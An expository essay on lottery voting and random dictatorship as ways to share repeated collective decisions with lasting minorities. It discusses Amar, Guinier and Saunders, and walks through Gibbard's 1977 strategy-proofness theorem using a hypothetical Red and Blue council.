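# Lotteries and Randomized Rules for Sharing Repeated Collective Decisions Fairly

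## What it means to settle a series of decisions by lot

In lottery voting, everyone casts a ballot and one ballot, drawn at random, decides the outcome. Economists and political theorists have discussed the method since about 1970. Much of the economic work is about whether adding chance to voting can remove the incentive to vote insincerely, while some political theorists have considered lottery voting as an alternative to majority rule for groups in which the same people lose vote after vote.

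Suppose a council of 60 Reds and 40 Blues has 50 yes-or-no questions to settle. On every question, all the Reds want one answer and all the Blues want the other. Under majority rule, Red wins all 50. If the council instead draws one of the 100 ballots at random for each question and adopts that ballot's answer, Blue has a 40 percent chance of winning each time. It can expect to win 20 of the 50, give or take a few.

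Majority rule satisfies 60 members on every question. The draw satisfies 60 when a Red ballot comes up and 40 when a Blue one does, for an average of 52. Similarly, in *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of research on voting rules that use chance, Brandt (2017) finds that when three voters divide two against one, the average voter has a 2/3 probability of satisfaction under majority rule and 5/9 under the draw. Because the draw satisfies fewer people on average, its defenders justify it by how it spreads the wins.

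### The basic terms

The council's 50 questions are a *decision series*, a run of collective decisions that the same population makes under the same rule. A *group share* is the fraction of decisions in a series that go the way the group wants. Majority rule gives Blue a group share of zero, and drawing ballots gives it 40 percent on average.

A group's share counts every result the group wanted, no matter whose ballot produced it, so the groups' shares need not add up to 100 percent. If all 100 members agreed on ten of the 50 questions, Blue would win those ten and an expected 16 of the other 40. Its expected share would then be 26 of 50, or 52 percent, even though the rule had treated it no better than before. Auditors should therefore look at the contested questions separately.

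A *lasting minority* is a group that loses most votes because the same people vote together each time. Imagine a second council that also splits 60 to 40 on every question, but with a fresh mix of members in the majority each time. The average member wins 30 questions out of 50 in both councils. In the mixed council nearly everyone wins close to 30, but in the Red and Blue council 60 people win all 50 and 40 people win none. The usual defence of majority rule, that those who lose today will win tomorrow, holds only in the mixed council.

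The members of a lasting minority need not share a race or a religion. *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (Amar, 1984), the law-journal article that gave lottery voting its name, includes libertarians and socialists in the United States among its examples. For Amar, a person's vote determines which group they belong to.

A *weighted lottery* is a draw in which the options have unequal chances, here set by how many people support each. *Random dictatorship*, also called lottery voting or random ballot, draws one voter at random and enacts that voter's first choice. "Dictatorship" is a technical term that makes the rule sound worse than it is, since nobody knows before the draw whose ballot will count, and in the council each draw settles only one question. With two options, random dictatorship gives each a chance equal to its share of the votes. With three or more, other weighted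 lotteries become possible, including some that use voters' second and third choices.

Random dictatorship gives every councillor the same 1 in 100 chance of casting the deciding ballot, but not the same chance of getting their way, which is 60 percent for a Red and 40 percent for a Blue. Saunders (2010) draws this distinction when he defines the procedure in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff had made the point forty years earlier, arguing that a citizen wants the law he prefers to pass and does not much care whether the ballot drawn is his own or a like-minded neighbour's.

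*Ex ante fairness* is the fairness of people's chances before the draw, and *ex post fairness* is the fairness of what they get after it. If the council ran its 50 draws honestly and Blue won 14, the procedure would have been fair ex ante, but Blue would still have won six fewer decisions than its proportional share.

### Chances, turns and money

A result of "60/40" can describe different arrangements. Brandt notes that the numbers such rules produce can represent either probabilities or shares of something divisible, such as time or a budget.

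Suppose the council must decide whether to sell an old hall it owns. A 60/40 split can only describe the chances of selling and keeping it. The council draws lots, the hall is sold or kept, and one group gets everything it wanted on that question while the other gets nothing.

If the question is how to use the hall, 60/40 can mean that Red's programme runs for 60 days in every 100 and Blue's for 40. Decisions can be shared the same way, with 30 of the 50 questions going to Red and 20 to Blue. A fixed schedule can produce these shares exactly, without using chance. Repeated draws produce them approximately, and anyone who proposes a lottery for a series of decisions is relying on that approximation.

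A group with 100,000 dollars to spend on grants can split it 60/40 by giving 60,000 dollars to Red's projects and 40,000 to Blue's at the same time, so neither side has to wait for a turn or depend on a lottery.

The reading matters for political stability as well as for fairness. Whenever the drum produces a Blue ballot, 60 of the 100 councillors face a result they voted against and have the numbers to resist. Brandt warns of this majority dissatisfaction after the draw, and adds that it cannot arise when the group divides a good in the same proportions instead of drawing for it. That seems right for money, but when the group divides time, a Red member may accept the calendar as a whole and still resent each Blue day. A group that can split the thing in dispute has little reason to draw for it. Lotteries are worth using when the options are all-or-nothing and the group has many such questions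 to settle.

### Many years or many districts

Draws even out only with repetition. The council repeats its draw over time, but a country could instead hold one draw in each of many districts on a single day, which is the main use Amar had in mind. Voters in each district would vote for a local representative, an official would draw one ballot, and the candidate named on it would take the seat. Amar calculates that in a legislature of 100 seats, a party with 5 percent support in every district would have at least a 90 percent chance of winning between two and eight seats.

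The gain over winner-take-all elections can be large. Amar cites a Mississippi redistricting case from the 1970s in which Black residents made up 39 percent of the population but were a minority of the voting-age population in all five districts. Where voting follows race, majority rule can shut such a group out of every seat. Drawing one ballot at random in each district would have given the group a substantial chance at each seat.

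But drawing ballots across districts shares out seats, not decisions. Amar's legislature still votes by majority, so a party with 40 of the 100 seats can lose every bill. He concedes this, but hopes minority legislators can bargain with and influence their colleagues. A Blue voter whose district drew a Red ballot also has to rely on Blue legislators from other districts.

When decisions in one place are repeatedly made by lot, the power to decide is shared over time. Amar also expects this within each district, where over the years "every group in a community would get its fair stint of representation." But a district that elects a representative every two years needs a century to make 50 draws, by which time the voters and probably the parties will have changed, whereas a council that settles one question a week makes 50 draws in a year. So evidence that lottery voting yields a proportional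 legislature on election night does not show that filling a single mayor's office by lot every four years would treat anybody proportionally within a lifetime.

### Where the idea came from

Ancient Athens drew lots for public office, and the Republic of Venice combined lots with voting. Venetian officials drew delegates at random from a general assembly, and the delegates then elected someone by a qualified majority. Molinari, an economist at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, modelled such elections in an assembly split into two factions and found that the random choice of delegates gave the smaller faction some probability of winning. Molinari's interpretation is that this made representation more equitable and may have helped keep the republic stable. Neither city chose winners by drawing a ballot at random. That method gives candidates with more support a better chance of winning, whereas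 a pure lottery for office gives popular and unpopular candidates the same chance.

The earliest modern version that Amar and Saunders cite is in Wolff's *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). Wolff imagined citizens writing their preferred law on slips of paper and an official drawing the winner from "a twirling basket". He used the device mainly to challenge the standard argument that majority rule gives everyone an equal chance of making their preferences law. He thought drawing slips came closer to that ideal, but he rejected it for general use. Chance is a proper way to settle matters when people don't know the consequences, or when a burden such as military service cannot be divided, but Wolff held that using it to settle plain disagreement would violate the citizens' autonomy.

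Economists came to the subject through an interest in what chance could do for voting in general, and lasting minorities were not their main concern. Brandt's survey traces one family of rules, the maximal lotteries (lotteries that no other lottery beats in expected majority comparisons), to work by Germain Kreweras in 1965. It dates the first formal studies of voting rules with random outcomes to Richard Zeckhauser in 1969, Peter Fishburn in 1972 and Michael Intriligator in 1973.

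Random dictatorship and its application to elections both date from 1973 or earlier. One common account instead credits the philosopher Allan Gibbard with first describing the rule in 1977, and Amar with first applying it to elections in 1984. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, introduces the drawn ballot as one of several "unattractive examples" and cites two discussions from 1973, both later than Wolff's basket. One is in his own *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, whose main theorem concerns voting without chance. The other is by Zeckhauser, who used the phrase "random dictator system" and described an election in which each voter writes a candidate's name on a ballot and the candidate on the drawn ballot wins.

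In 1977, Gibbard proved a theorem characterising every rule of this kind that is *strategy-proof*, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting preferences. It follows that, with three or more options and no ties in voters' rankings, random dictatorships (possibly with unequal chances for different voters) are the only strategy-proof rules that never choose an option everyone ranks below the same alternative. Gibbard credits this corollary to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. Later that year, Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved a companion result on rules that limit the role of chance.

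Bruce Ackerman revived the idea in political theory in *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980), where he discussed it for a few pages and invited others to develop it. Amar explicitly accepted the invitation. His appears to be the first extended proposal to choose a legislature by drawn ballots, though others had already mentioned electing someone that way. He presented it as a thought experiment that no country had tried, and he opposed using the method for individual bills. Saunders, by contrast, treated lottery voting as a possible procedure for groups that make their decisions directly. The Red and Blue council is such a group, so Amar's objections apply fully to it.

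### What a group adopting such a rule has to decide

The council would first have to decide whether it owes Blue a share of the decisions, or only a vote and a fair hearing. If it does owe a share, it would then have to choose a lottery. Drawing one ballot is simple and hard to manipulate, but it ignores everything below the ballot's first choice, so it can miss a compromise that most Reds and most Blues would have been content with.

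The length of the series also matters, because Blue's chance of winning nothing is about 8 percent over five questions but negligible over 50. Before anyone knows the results of the draws, the council should also decide whether it would owe Blue anything further after a bad run, or whether giving Blue a fair chance was enough.

Some questions may not be suitable for a lottery. Amar points out that the losers of a lottery on a bill could reintroduce it the next day and draw again, and that an eccentric who wins a governorship by lot can do far more damage than one who wins one of fifty seats. Other questions can be settled by lot once but cause problems when drawn repeatedly. If control of a transport plan changes at every draw, the town may be left with half a tramway and half a ring road. The council could let one draw govern a *block* of consecutive periods, but longer blocks mean fewer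 draws, which leaves more to luck.

Finally, the body making the decisions may not need to draw lots at all. It could keep a running account and give the next decision to whichever faction has fallen behind, or fix a calendar of 30 Red turns and 20 Blue ones. The calendar gives exact shares without luck, but it also tells everyone in advance whose turn is coming, so a faction that controls the agenda can save the important questions for its own turns.

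## Why each group might be owed a share of the decisions

Suppose the Red and Blue council has counted every ballot honestly, heard Blue's speakers out and voted them down 50 times, all without breaking its own rules. Anyone who thinks the council still owes Blue something needs an argument that a vote and a hearing are not enough. Amar, Saunders and the legal scholar Lani Guinier have each made one. Amar argues for seats in a legislature, Guinier for turns at winning, and Saunders for a chance in every decision.

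### Seats without boundary lines

The promise that today's losers will win tomorrow depends on groups forming different alliances on different issues, and conceding what matters less to them to win what matters more. In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, Amar argues that this promise fails for groups that almost always lose, since a minority of 10 percent may lose every time. When he wrote, Black Americans made up about 12 percent of the population but only about 1 percent of elected officials, which he considered a predictable result of the voting rules.

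American law already had two remedies, but Amar thought both were inadequate. Judges could strike down laws that harmed minorities, but they had to decide which minorities deserved protection and how much, and voters could not remove federal judges who decided badly. Governments could promote integration until the minority was no longer separate, but this might erode the group's culture, and many white Americans fought integration or moved away. Amar preferred to change how voters choose legislators.

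One way to do that is to draw districts in which the minority forms a local majority. But whoever draws the map decides which voters will hold power in each district, and no map can help a group whose members are scattered. Choosing each district's winner by picking a ballot at random makes the map matter much less. Amar's party with 5 percent support would win five of 100 seats on average, wherever its supporters live. If they make up the whole electorate of five districts, it wins exactly five seats. If they are spread evenly, the number varies, but the chance of winning none is below 0.6 percent. Officials also don't have to decide who counts as a minority, because voters group themselves by how they vote.

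A group can have its share of seats and still lose every decision. To argue that it is also owed a share of the decisions, one has to show that losing every time is itself unfair.

### Reciprocity and taking turns

Guinier came to that question as a litigator. In the mid-1980s she represented Black voters in Phillips County, Arkansas, where candidates for county office had to win a majority of the votes cast or face a run-off. Black residents were 53 percent of the population but 44 percent of the electorate, and people voted almost entirely by race. A Black candidate could come first when several white candidates split the white vote, then lose the run-off two weeks later. No Black candidate had won a countywide election that century. Guinier recalls in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (the title of both a 1994 book and a talk about it) that her side lost because the judge saw a challenge to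 the majority requirement as a challenge to democracy.

Guinier argues that majority rule is fair only if the majority can change. A majority that might lose supporters and be in the minority next year has a reason to treat today's losers as it would want them to treat it. She takes this idea from James Madison and compares it to the golden rule. A permanent majority has no such reason, so people who can never join it have lost the assurance that made majority rule acceptable to them. They might still hope that like-minded voters elsewhere will elect someone to speak for them, but Guinier points out in *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power* that this hope also fails when the same group is the majority in every district.

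Guinier illustrates her alternative to winner-take-all with a story about her four-year-old son. A children's magazine pictured six children choosing a game, four for tag and two for hide and seek, and asked readers to count hands. Her son said they would play both, tag first. Guinier calls this a "taking-turns solution" and, in *Tests of Political Fairness*, ties taking turns to proportionality. But her son's solution was not proportional, because it gave each game one turn and the larger group only got to go first. Proportional turns would mean two games of tag for every game of hide and seek. The story is a good argument that the two children should get something, but it doesn't settle how much.

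Guinier proposed cumulative voting, in which a voter with five votes for five seats may put all five on one candidate, and, for some legislatures, voting rules that would give minorities more power. Neither remedy uses a lottery. In *Lani Guinier and the Dilemmas of American Democracy* (1995), a review of her book, Briffault agrees with her that majority rule is legitimate only if everyone has an equal opportunity to be in the majority. But he rejects her remedy for legislatures because he doubts that it can stay neutral about what they enact and fears that enforcing it would invite heavy outside interference.

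Drawing a ballot at random would address part of Briffault's worry. A court supervising the lottery would need to check only that the ballots were genuine and the draw was honest. It would not have to decide whether a particular law counted as a win for the minority, as a court supervising a legislature under Guinier's scheme might.

### Equal chances of deciding

Saunders defines democracy as a group's decisions responding appropriately to its members' expressed wishes, and political equality as each member having equal influence or an equal chance of influence. Majority rule is the further idea that the option with the most votes should win. Lottery voting is democratic and politically equal by these definitions, but it is not majority rule. Someone who believes in both democracy and equality therefore still needs a reason to prefer majority rule.

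The argument so far shows only that a council may draw ballots, not that it owes Blue a draw. Saunders gives some support for the stronger claim with an example of nine voters, five of whom always vote together. The other four can never affect a result. He suggests that for them, agreeing to majority rule is like agreeing to settle a dispute by tossing a biased coin.

"Influence" here could mean that each vote adds one to the tally, in which case all nine voters have it equally. It could also mean being able to change the result given how the others vote. In that sense the four have none, but neither does any individual Red in the 60/40 council, since a single defection still leaves Red ahead by 59 to 41. The Reds don't complain because they get what they want. So a lasting minority's grievance seems to be at least partly about results, even though Saunders insists that democracy is about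 respecting each person's agency and that nobody has a right to equal satisfaction.

Saunders's argument from self-determination appeals to results. Suppose five people disagree with three over eight decisions. Under majority rule, each of the five gets their way eight times, for a total of 40 "units" of self-determination, and the three get none. If the five instead decide five questions and the three decide three, the total falls to 34, but all eight people have some. An editor of the journal asked whether taking part in a vote might be self-determination enough, even for those who lose. Saunders replied that everyone would then be self-determining under a lottery too, so the point doesn't favor majority rule. He is right, but by the same reasoning the point gives no reason to prefer a lottery.

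He also borrows from a debate about rescue. If you can save either one person or five others, the philosopher John Taurek would toss a coin, so that everyone has an even chance. T. M. Scanlon would save the five, because under a coin toss the extra people could object that their presence made no difference. A weighted lottery, with a 1/6 chance for the one and 5/6 for the five, gives every person's claim some weight. *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* (Saunders 2009) defends this option against Scanlon and others, and the later article argues that it suits politics better than rescue. If a rescue lottery favours the one, four more people die than if it favours the five, but when a council disagrees about how to use a hall, neither result need be worse overall.

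### What majority rule has in its favour

The best-known formal result in favor of majority rule is May's theorem. It shows that, with two options, majority rule is the only non-random rule that always gives a verdict, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. As Saunders notes, the theorem excludes lotteries, so it cannot show that majority rule is better than a lottery. Drawing a ballot at random also has looser versions of these properties. In the council, each vote that moves to Blue raises Blue's chance of winning by one percentage point, while under majority rule Blue could grow from 40 members to 49 and still lose every decision.

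The political theorist David Miller objected to Saunders that discussion might move opinion from an even split to 75/25, yet the side that lost the argument could still win the lottery. Saunders answered that a quarter of the group remained unconvinced, and that majority rule can be just as unresponsive to persuasion. For example, if discussion moves opinion from 90/10 to 60/40, the minority has been far more persuasive but still loses.

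A group has a weaker claim to a share of the decisions when the question has a correct answer. If Blue is wrong about whether a bridge will hold, it has no claim to decide 40 percent of such questions. Majority voting is also more likely to find the right answer under the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, while a ballot drawn at random will be right only 60 percent of the time. Saunders doubts that the theorem's conditions hold for most political decisions, but he limits his case for lotteries to conflicts in which no option is objectively terrible, and he excludes purely factual disputes.

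Andrew Rehfeld argued in *The Concept of Constituency* (2005) that a minority's permanence suggests it should not get its way, citing the Ku Klux Klan as an example. Saunders replies that the Klan's policies are wrong because they are unjust, and would be just as wrong if a majority supported them. He adds that some minorities, such as cultural groups, stay small because they have difficulty making their case to the mainstream. His reply answers the Klan example, but Rehfeld's objection keeps some force against views that are neither unjust nor misunderstood, merely unconvincing.

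Graber (1996) raised a related difficulty for Guinier. He reads the *Federalist Papers*, the essays written in support of the American constitution, as favouring institutions that reduce the influence of every prejudice rather than represent all prejudices equally. A proportional lottery treats prejudices and interests alike, so whoever adopts one has to keep the worst options off the ballot by other means.

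Rehfeld also proposed that members of the majority sometimes vote with the minority out of fairness. Saunders thinks they would have no way to coordinate. In the council, Blue needs 11 Reds to cross over on the same question. If 60 Reds each decide privately when to do so, there may never be 11 at once. A party leader could organise them, but Blue's share of the decisions would then depend on the Reds' goodwill.

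### Who gets their way, and how often

The simplest argument for majority rule is that it satisfies more people. The strength of this argument depends on whether the same people keep winning. The table shows the share of decisions that go a member's way in a council that always divides 60 to 40.

| | Majority rule | Drawing one ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Same 60 people always together: each Red | 100% | 60% |
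| Same 60 people always together: each Blue | 0% | 40% |
| Same 60 people always together: average member | 60% | 52% |
| Everyone equally likely to be among the 60 each time: each member | 60% | 52% |

The draw satisfies 60 members six times in ten and the other 40 members four times in ten. The average member is therefore satisfied 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), eight percentage points less than under majority rule.

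When everyone is equally likely to be in the majority, every member would do better under majority rule than under a lottery, so a lottery would be hard to justify to any of them. Saunders accepts this, and writes that lottery voting is worth considering only where a persistent minority would otherwise have no part in the decisions.

With fixed groups, the average falls by the same eight points, but some people gain. Each Red drops from 100 percent to 60 and each Blue rises from zero to 40. Since each Red loses as much as each Blue gains, the average falls only because there are more Reds. The drop in the average depends on the split. It is zero at 50/50, peaks at 12.5 points at 75/25, and is back to eight at 90/10.

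Whether Blue's gain is worth the loss depends on whether a first win matters more than a fiftieth. If all wins count equally, majority rule produces more total value. But if the value of wins to a person rises with the square root of their number, each extra win adds less than the one before, and giving Red 30 of the 50 decisions and Blue 20 produces about 20 percent more total value than letting Red win them all. The square root is an arbitrary choice, but it shows that someone can care about total satisfaction and still prefer to share. In the council with shifting majorities, the lottery does worse on any scale, because it gives each person 26 wins instead of 30.

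Most real groups fall between these extremes. Suppose 20 of the 50 questions divide Red from Blue, and the other 30 split the council 60/40 along new lines each time. Under majority rule, a Red can expect to win 38 questions and a Blue 18. If the council draws a ballot for all 50, a Red can expect to win 27.6 and a Blue 23.6. If it draws only for the 20 questions that divide Red from Blue and votes on the rest, they can expect to win 30 and 26. Both groups do better with the limited lottery than with the general one. The council should therefore draw only on questions where the same people keep losing, provided it can identify those questions before anyone knows how the draw would turn out.

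### What a share should be proportional to

If Blue should have a share, 40 percent is the obvious figure, but others are possible. Saunders tests the idea of giving each group an equal share by imagining a society in which three-quarters of the people are economizers, who always want the cheaper option, and the rest are aesthetes, who will pay for trees and clean streets. If the society faces four such decisions, it seems unfair for the economizers to win all four. But if the groups toss a coin or alternate, the aesthetes can expect to win two, which also seems too many for a quarter of the population, and one looks about right.

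Equal shares also have a practical weakness. If Blue splits into two parties of 20 members, a rule that treats groups equally will raise their combined share from a half to two-thirds, even though no one's views have changed. When shares follow size, each party gets 20 percent and nobody gains by splitting. The council also doesn't need to keep an official list of groups, as it would with a rota. *Guaranteed Rotation in Office* (Goodin and Lepora, 2015) suggests a strict rota, in which groups take turns in office, for some divided societies with persistent minorities. Equal turns may be easier to defend where two communities have made peace as partners than in a council where members can form new groups at any time.

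A rule that shares decisions by group size has to define size. In Phillips County, Black residents would have had a 44 percent chance in a draw among ballots cast and 53 percent in a draw among all residents. The authorities helped create this gap. According to Guinier, they moved polling places in Black neighbourhoods about eleven times in two years, and 40 percent of Black residents had no access to a car, truck or van, compared with 10 percent of white residents. A lottery over ballots preserves the effects of every obstacle that kept people from voting, so a community that adopts one has to look at turnout before it calls the shares fair.

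Need is a strong reason to choose policies that help a group, but a weaker reason to give that group a larger share of the decisions. Saunders's distinction between rule for the people and rule by the people helps explain the difference. In Phillips County, income per head among Black residents was about half that of white residents, and one could argue that the poorer group should decide more often. But a lasting minority can be rich, and a poor group may use its turns on questions that have nothing to do with poverty. If people lack income or transport, a guaranteed budget or a legal right will help them more reliably than extra wins across a mixed series of decisions.

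The rival view that is harder to answer is Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's proposal that a person's say in a decision should be proportional to how much it affects them. Saunders allows for this, since a weighted lottery can give some people more ballots than others. Suppose a new road would run past Blue's houses. If the council gave each Blue three ballots and each Red one, Blue would have 120 of the 180 ballots and a two-thirds chance of stopping the road.

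It is hard to decide how much each side has at stake. Both sides will exaggerate, and if the council settles the matter by majority vote, Red will be setting Blue's chances. The council could instead borrow from cumulative voting and give every member 50 ballots for the whole series, letting them use several on one question and have fewer left for the others. Nobody would have to certify anyone's stake, but members could now gain by guessing where others would use their ballots, so the rule would lose much of the simplicity of drawing from one ballot per person.

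Shares based on size already account for stakes to some extent. If Blue has a 40 percent chance of winning each question, it can expect to win 40 percent of the total importance it attaches to them, however that importance is distributed. But such shares don't protect Blue when one question outweighs the rest. If the road matters more to Blue than the other 49 questions together, Blue can win 20 small decisions, lose the road, and have little reason to feel that it received its share.

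## Random dictatorship and what Gibbard's theorem proves about it

When three or four plans compete for the same site, a council could choose one by drawing a ballot or by using some other lottery. The main argument for drawing a ballot is Gibbard's 1977 theorem, which shows that every other lottery either gives some voter a reason to lie, treats voters unequally, or sometimes picks a dominated option, meaning one that every voter ranks below some other available option. The theorem applies to fewer situations than people sometimes suppose, and it does not cover the Red and Blue council's yes-or-no questions.

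### Why an honest ballot is best

Each of the 100 councillors has a 1 in 100 chance of having her ballot drawn. Her ballot decides the outcome alone if it is drawn and otherwise has no effect, so she should write down her favourite option, as she would if the decision were entirely hers. If she writes her second choice because her favourite looks hopeless, she moves one percentage point of probability from the option she likes best to one she likes less, and gets nothing in return. When the option with the most votes simply wins, the same move can make sense, because a vote for a hopeless option does nothing to stop a bad one.

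Lederer points out in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) that rules open to manipulation favor voters who can find out how others will vote, and not everyone has the time or money for that. Honesty also matters in a series of decisions because a group's chance of getting its plan is proportional to its size only if ballots show what people want. If half of Blue's 40 members voted tactically for the less objectionable of two Red plans, Blue's own plan would have a 20 percent chance instead of 40.

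### What the theorem says

Gibbard considers a community that must choose exactly one option from a finite set. Each voter ranks all the options, without ties. A *decision scheme* is any rule that turns all the voters' rankings into a lottery, which gives each option a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. Ordinary voting rules are decision schemes that give one option a probability of one.

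Such a scheme is strategy-proof if no voter can raise her expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever the other voters do and however strongly she prefers one option to the next.

A scheme is *unilateral* if only one fixed voter's ballot has any effect, and *duple* if only two fixed options can ever win. A *probability mixture* of schemes picks one scheme at random to apply, with odds fixed before anyone votes.

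Gibbard proved that a decision scheme is strategy-proof if and only if it is a probability mixture of schemes that are each unilateral or duple and that all meet two conditions. Moving an option up a ballot must never reduce its chance of being chosen, and when a voter reorders only her top few options, their combined chance must stay the same. Without these conditions, a unilateral scheme could reward lying, for example by enacting the voter's last choice.

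Random dictatorship is such a mixture, with one unilateral scheme per voter. Another of Gibbard's examples is also such a mixture, with one duple scheme per possible pair of options. In it, an official draws two options from a hat and the voters choose between them by majority.

Sonnenschein's corollary narrows these schemes to random dictatorships when there are at least three options and dominated options have no chance of winning. If the scheme must also treat all voters alike, every ballot must have the same chance of being drawn, which leaves only the uniform draw. Lederer notes that this last result still holds if the ban on dominated options is replaced by the weaker condition that an option everyone ranks first must win for certain.

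Gibbard called mixtures of unilateral and duple schemes "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions, and concluded that strategy-proofness requires giving up too much. Brandt finds Gibbard's theorem on randomized rules much more positive than his 1973 theorem, which Mark Satterthwaite proved independently. The earlier theorem shows that any strategy-proof rule that doesn't use chance and has three or more possible winners must make one fixed voter a dictator. Giving every voter an equal chance of deciding is far fairer. Gibbard disliked letting a single ballot decide, but for a group that wants minorities to win sometimes, this gives them the chance.

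Another of Gibbard's corollaries supports his gloomier view. Suppose 60 Reds value plan X at 1, Y at 0.7 and Z at 0, while 40 Blues value Z at 1, Y at 0.5 and X at 0. Drawing one ballot at random gives each Red an expected value of 0.6 and each Blue 0.4, so everyone would do better if Y won for certain. Gibbard showed that with three or more options, the only strategy-proof schemes that never produce a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one are outright dictatorships. So a random dictatorship will sometimes miss a compromise like Y, and no fair scheme can avoid all such losses without giving somebody a reason to lie. The councillors could all promise to write Y, but each would then gain by secretly writing her favourite.

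### How the proof works

The proof studies the smallest possible change to a ballot, a swap of two neighbouring options, and asks how much probability it moves.

Suppose a voter ranks X just above Y and then swaps them. Under a strategy-proof scheme, the swap cannot change the chance of any third option. If it changed the combined chance of the options ranked above the pair, a voter who cared almost exclusively about getting one of those options would submit whichever order made that chance higher, even if it was false. The same argument applies to any group of options that fills the top places on both versions of the ballot, and together these cases fix the chance of every option except X and Y. The swap also can't lower Y's chance, because then a voter who preferred X to Y could raise X's chance by ranking Y above it.

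These two properties are also enough for strategy-proofness. A voter can turn the true ballot into any false one through a series of swaps, each lifting an option over one the voter truly prefers. If a swap moves any probability, it moves it from a better option to a worse one, so the false ballot can't help the voter.

Next, suppose a second voter swaps a different pair on her own ballot. At least one of X and Y is outside that pair, so its chance stays the same, whether or not the first voter has made her swap. The first voter's swap therefore has the same effect with or without the second voter's. That effect can depend only on the first voter's ballot and on how the other voters rank X against Y. Gibbard shows that it is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the first voter's ballot and one that depends only on how everybody ranks X against Y.

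The last step splits the scheme into unilateral and duple schemes that add up to it. Each swap a voter could make moves at least some minimum amount of probability, however the others vote, and these minimums together form her unilateral scheme. Once every voter's unilateral scheme is subtracted, the remaining influence on X and Y depends only on how voters rank those two, so it can be assigned to a duple scheme that chooses between them. The only other component is the chance an option keeps even when everyone ranks it last. No ballot affects that chance, so it counts as a unilateral scheme whose one voter has no influence.

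For example, suppose the council tosses a coin to decide between drawing a ballot and drawing a pair of options for a majority vote. Each councillor's ballot has a 1 in 200 chance of deciding alone, so a councillor who swaps her top two options always moves at least half a percentage point of probability from one to the other. This half point comes from the unilateral part of the rule. She moves more only if her swap also affects the majority between those two options, and the extra comes from the duple part.

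Sonnenschein's corollary follows quickly. A duple scheme for X and Y must pick one of them even when every voter ranks a third option Z above both. That pick would be dominated, so the mixture cannot contain any duple schemes. Now suppose a unilateral scheme gives Y some chance although its voter ranks X higher. The other ballots don't affect this scheme, so Y keeps that chance even when everyone else also ranks X above Y. Y is then dominated, and the condition forbids giving a dominated option any chance. Each unilateral scheme must therefore always enact its voter's first choice, and a mixture of such schemes is a random dictatorship.

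### A dominated option wins

Suppose the council has four plans for a site. Forty percent of members rank them A, D, B, C; 35 percent rank them B, C, A, D; and 25 percent rank them C, A, D, B. Every member ranks A above D, perhaps because D is the same building at a higher price.

If the council draws one ballot, A, B and C have chances of 40, 35 and 25 percent, and D has none. If it instead draws two plans and votes between them, each of the six possible pairs is equally likely. A beats B 65 to 35 and D 100 to 0. C beats A and D, each 60 to 40. B beats C 75 to 25, and D beats B 65 to 35. A and C therefore win two pairs each, and B and D win one each.

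Zeckhauser suggested a third rule that gives each voter several tickets for her first choice and fewer for her second. The table uses three tickets for the first choice and one for the second.

| Plan | Members ranking it first | Draw one ballot | Three tickets for first choice, one for second | Majority vote between two drawn plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 36.25% | 33.3% |
| B | 35% | 35% | 26.25% | 16.7% |
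| C | 25% | 25% | 27.5% | 33.3% |
| D | 0% | 0% | 10% | 16.7% |

All three rules are strategy-proof, but only the first rules out D. With the pair draw, the council has a one in six chance of choosing between B and D, in which case it enacts a plan that every member likes less than A.

The pair draw also does not give groups shares in line with their size. B has more first-choice supporters than C but only half C's chance of winning. With only two plans, the official would always draw the same pair, so the rule would become majority rule and a lasting minority would again win nothing.

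One repair, striking out dominated plans before drawing the pair, can give a member a reason to lie. With honest ballots, D is struck out, and A, B and C each win one of the three remaining pairs, so each has a one-third chance. But a member whose true ranking is A, D, B, C could falsely rank D first. Her ballot would then put D above A, so D would no longer be dominated and would stay in the draw. The chances would be those in the table's last column. B's chance would fall from a third to a sixth, and D, which she prefers to B, would gain that sixth.

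### Where the theorem gives no reason to draw lots

With two options, majority rule is also strategy-proof, because a Red who votes for Blue's answer can only make Red's answer less likely to pass. Majority rule is then a duple scheme, which the theorem allows, and neither option is dominated unless everyone agrees. All 50 questions in the Red and Blue council have two answers, so a member who wants the council to draw ballots can't rely on the theorem and has to argue from fairness.

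A group can't extend this result to several options by splitting the choice into a series of two-way votes. Suppose the council first votes between A and B, then puts the winner against C. If everyone votes honestly, A beats B and then loses to C, which A's supporters rank last. If A's supporters all vote for B in the first round instead, B wins that round and then beats C by 75 to 25, so they avoid C.

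Majority rule can also work well with many options when preferences are simple enough. Suppose the options are budgets of different sizes, and each voter likes a budget less the further it is from her ideal. Choosing the middle voter's ideal budget is strategy-proof and uses no chance. Gibbard's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that voters may hold any ranking. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) examines how far such exceptions extend by studying collections of rankings in which some option always beats every other option head to head (a *Condorcet winner*), after a tie-break if necessary. On these collections, the only strategy-proof rules under which every option can win are random dictatorships, choosing the Condorcet winner, and mixtures of the two. On larger collections that meet a technical condition, only random dictatorships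 qualify. So before a group cites Gibbard in favour of a lottery, it should check whether its disagreements run along a single line, as disputes over spending levels often do.

The theorem also covers only one decision. One could treat the council's 50 questions as a single choice among about a quadrillion combined outcomes (2 to the power of 50). If members could rank those outcomes in any order, Sonnenschein's corollary would apply, and the council would have to draw one member and let her settle all 50 questions. Blue would then have a 40 percent chance of deciding every question and a 60 percent chance of deciding none, which is not what defenders of shares want.

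Fifty separate draws remain strategy-proof if two conditions hold. First, each member's favourite answer to one question must be the same however the others turn out. A councillor who wants a tramway along both halves of a route or along neither has no true favourite for the northern half alone. Second, neither the draws nor the questions on the agenda can depend on how anyone voted before. If a rule gave better odds to recent losers, a member might vote to lose a question she cared little about in order to improve her odds on later ones. When both conditions hold, a member's ballot on any question affects only that question, so the argument that a single draw is strategy-proof applies to each draw.

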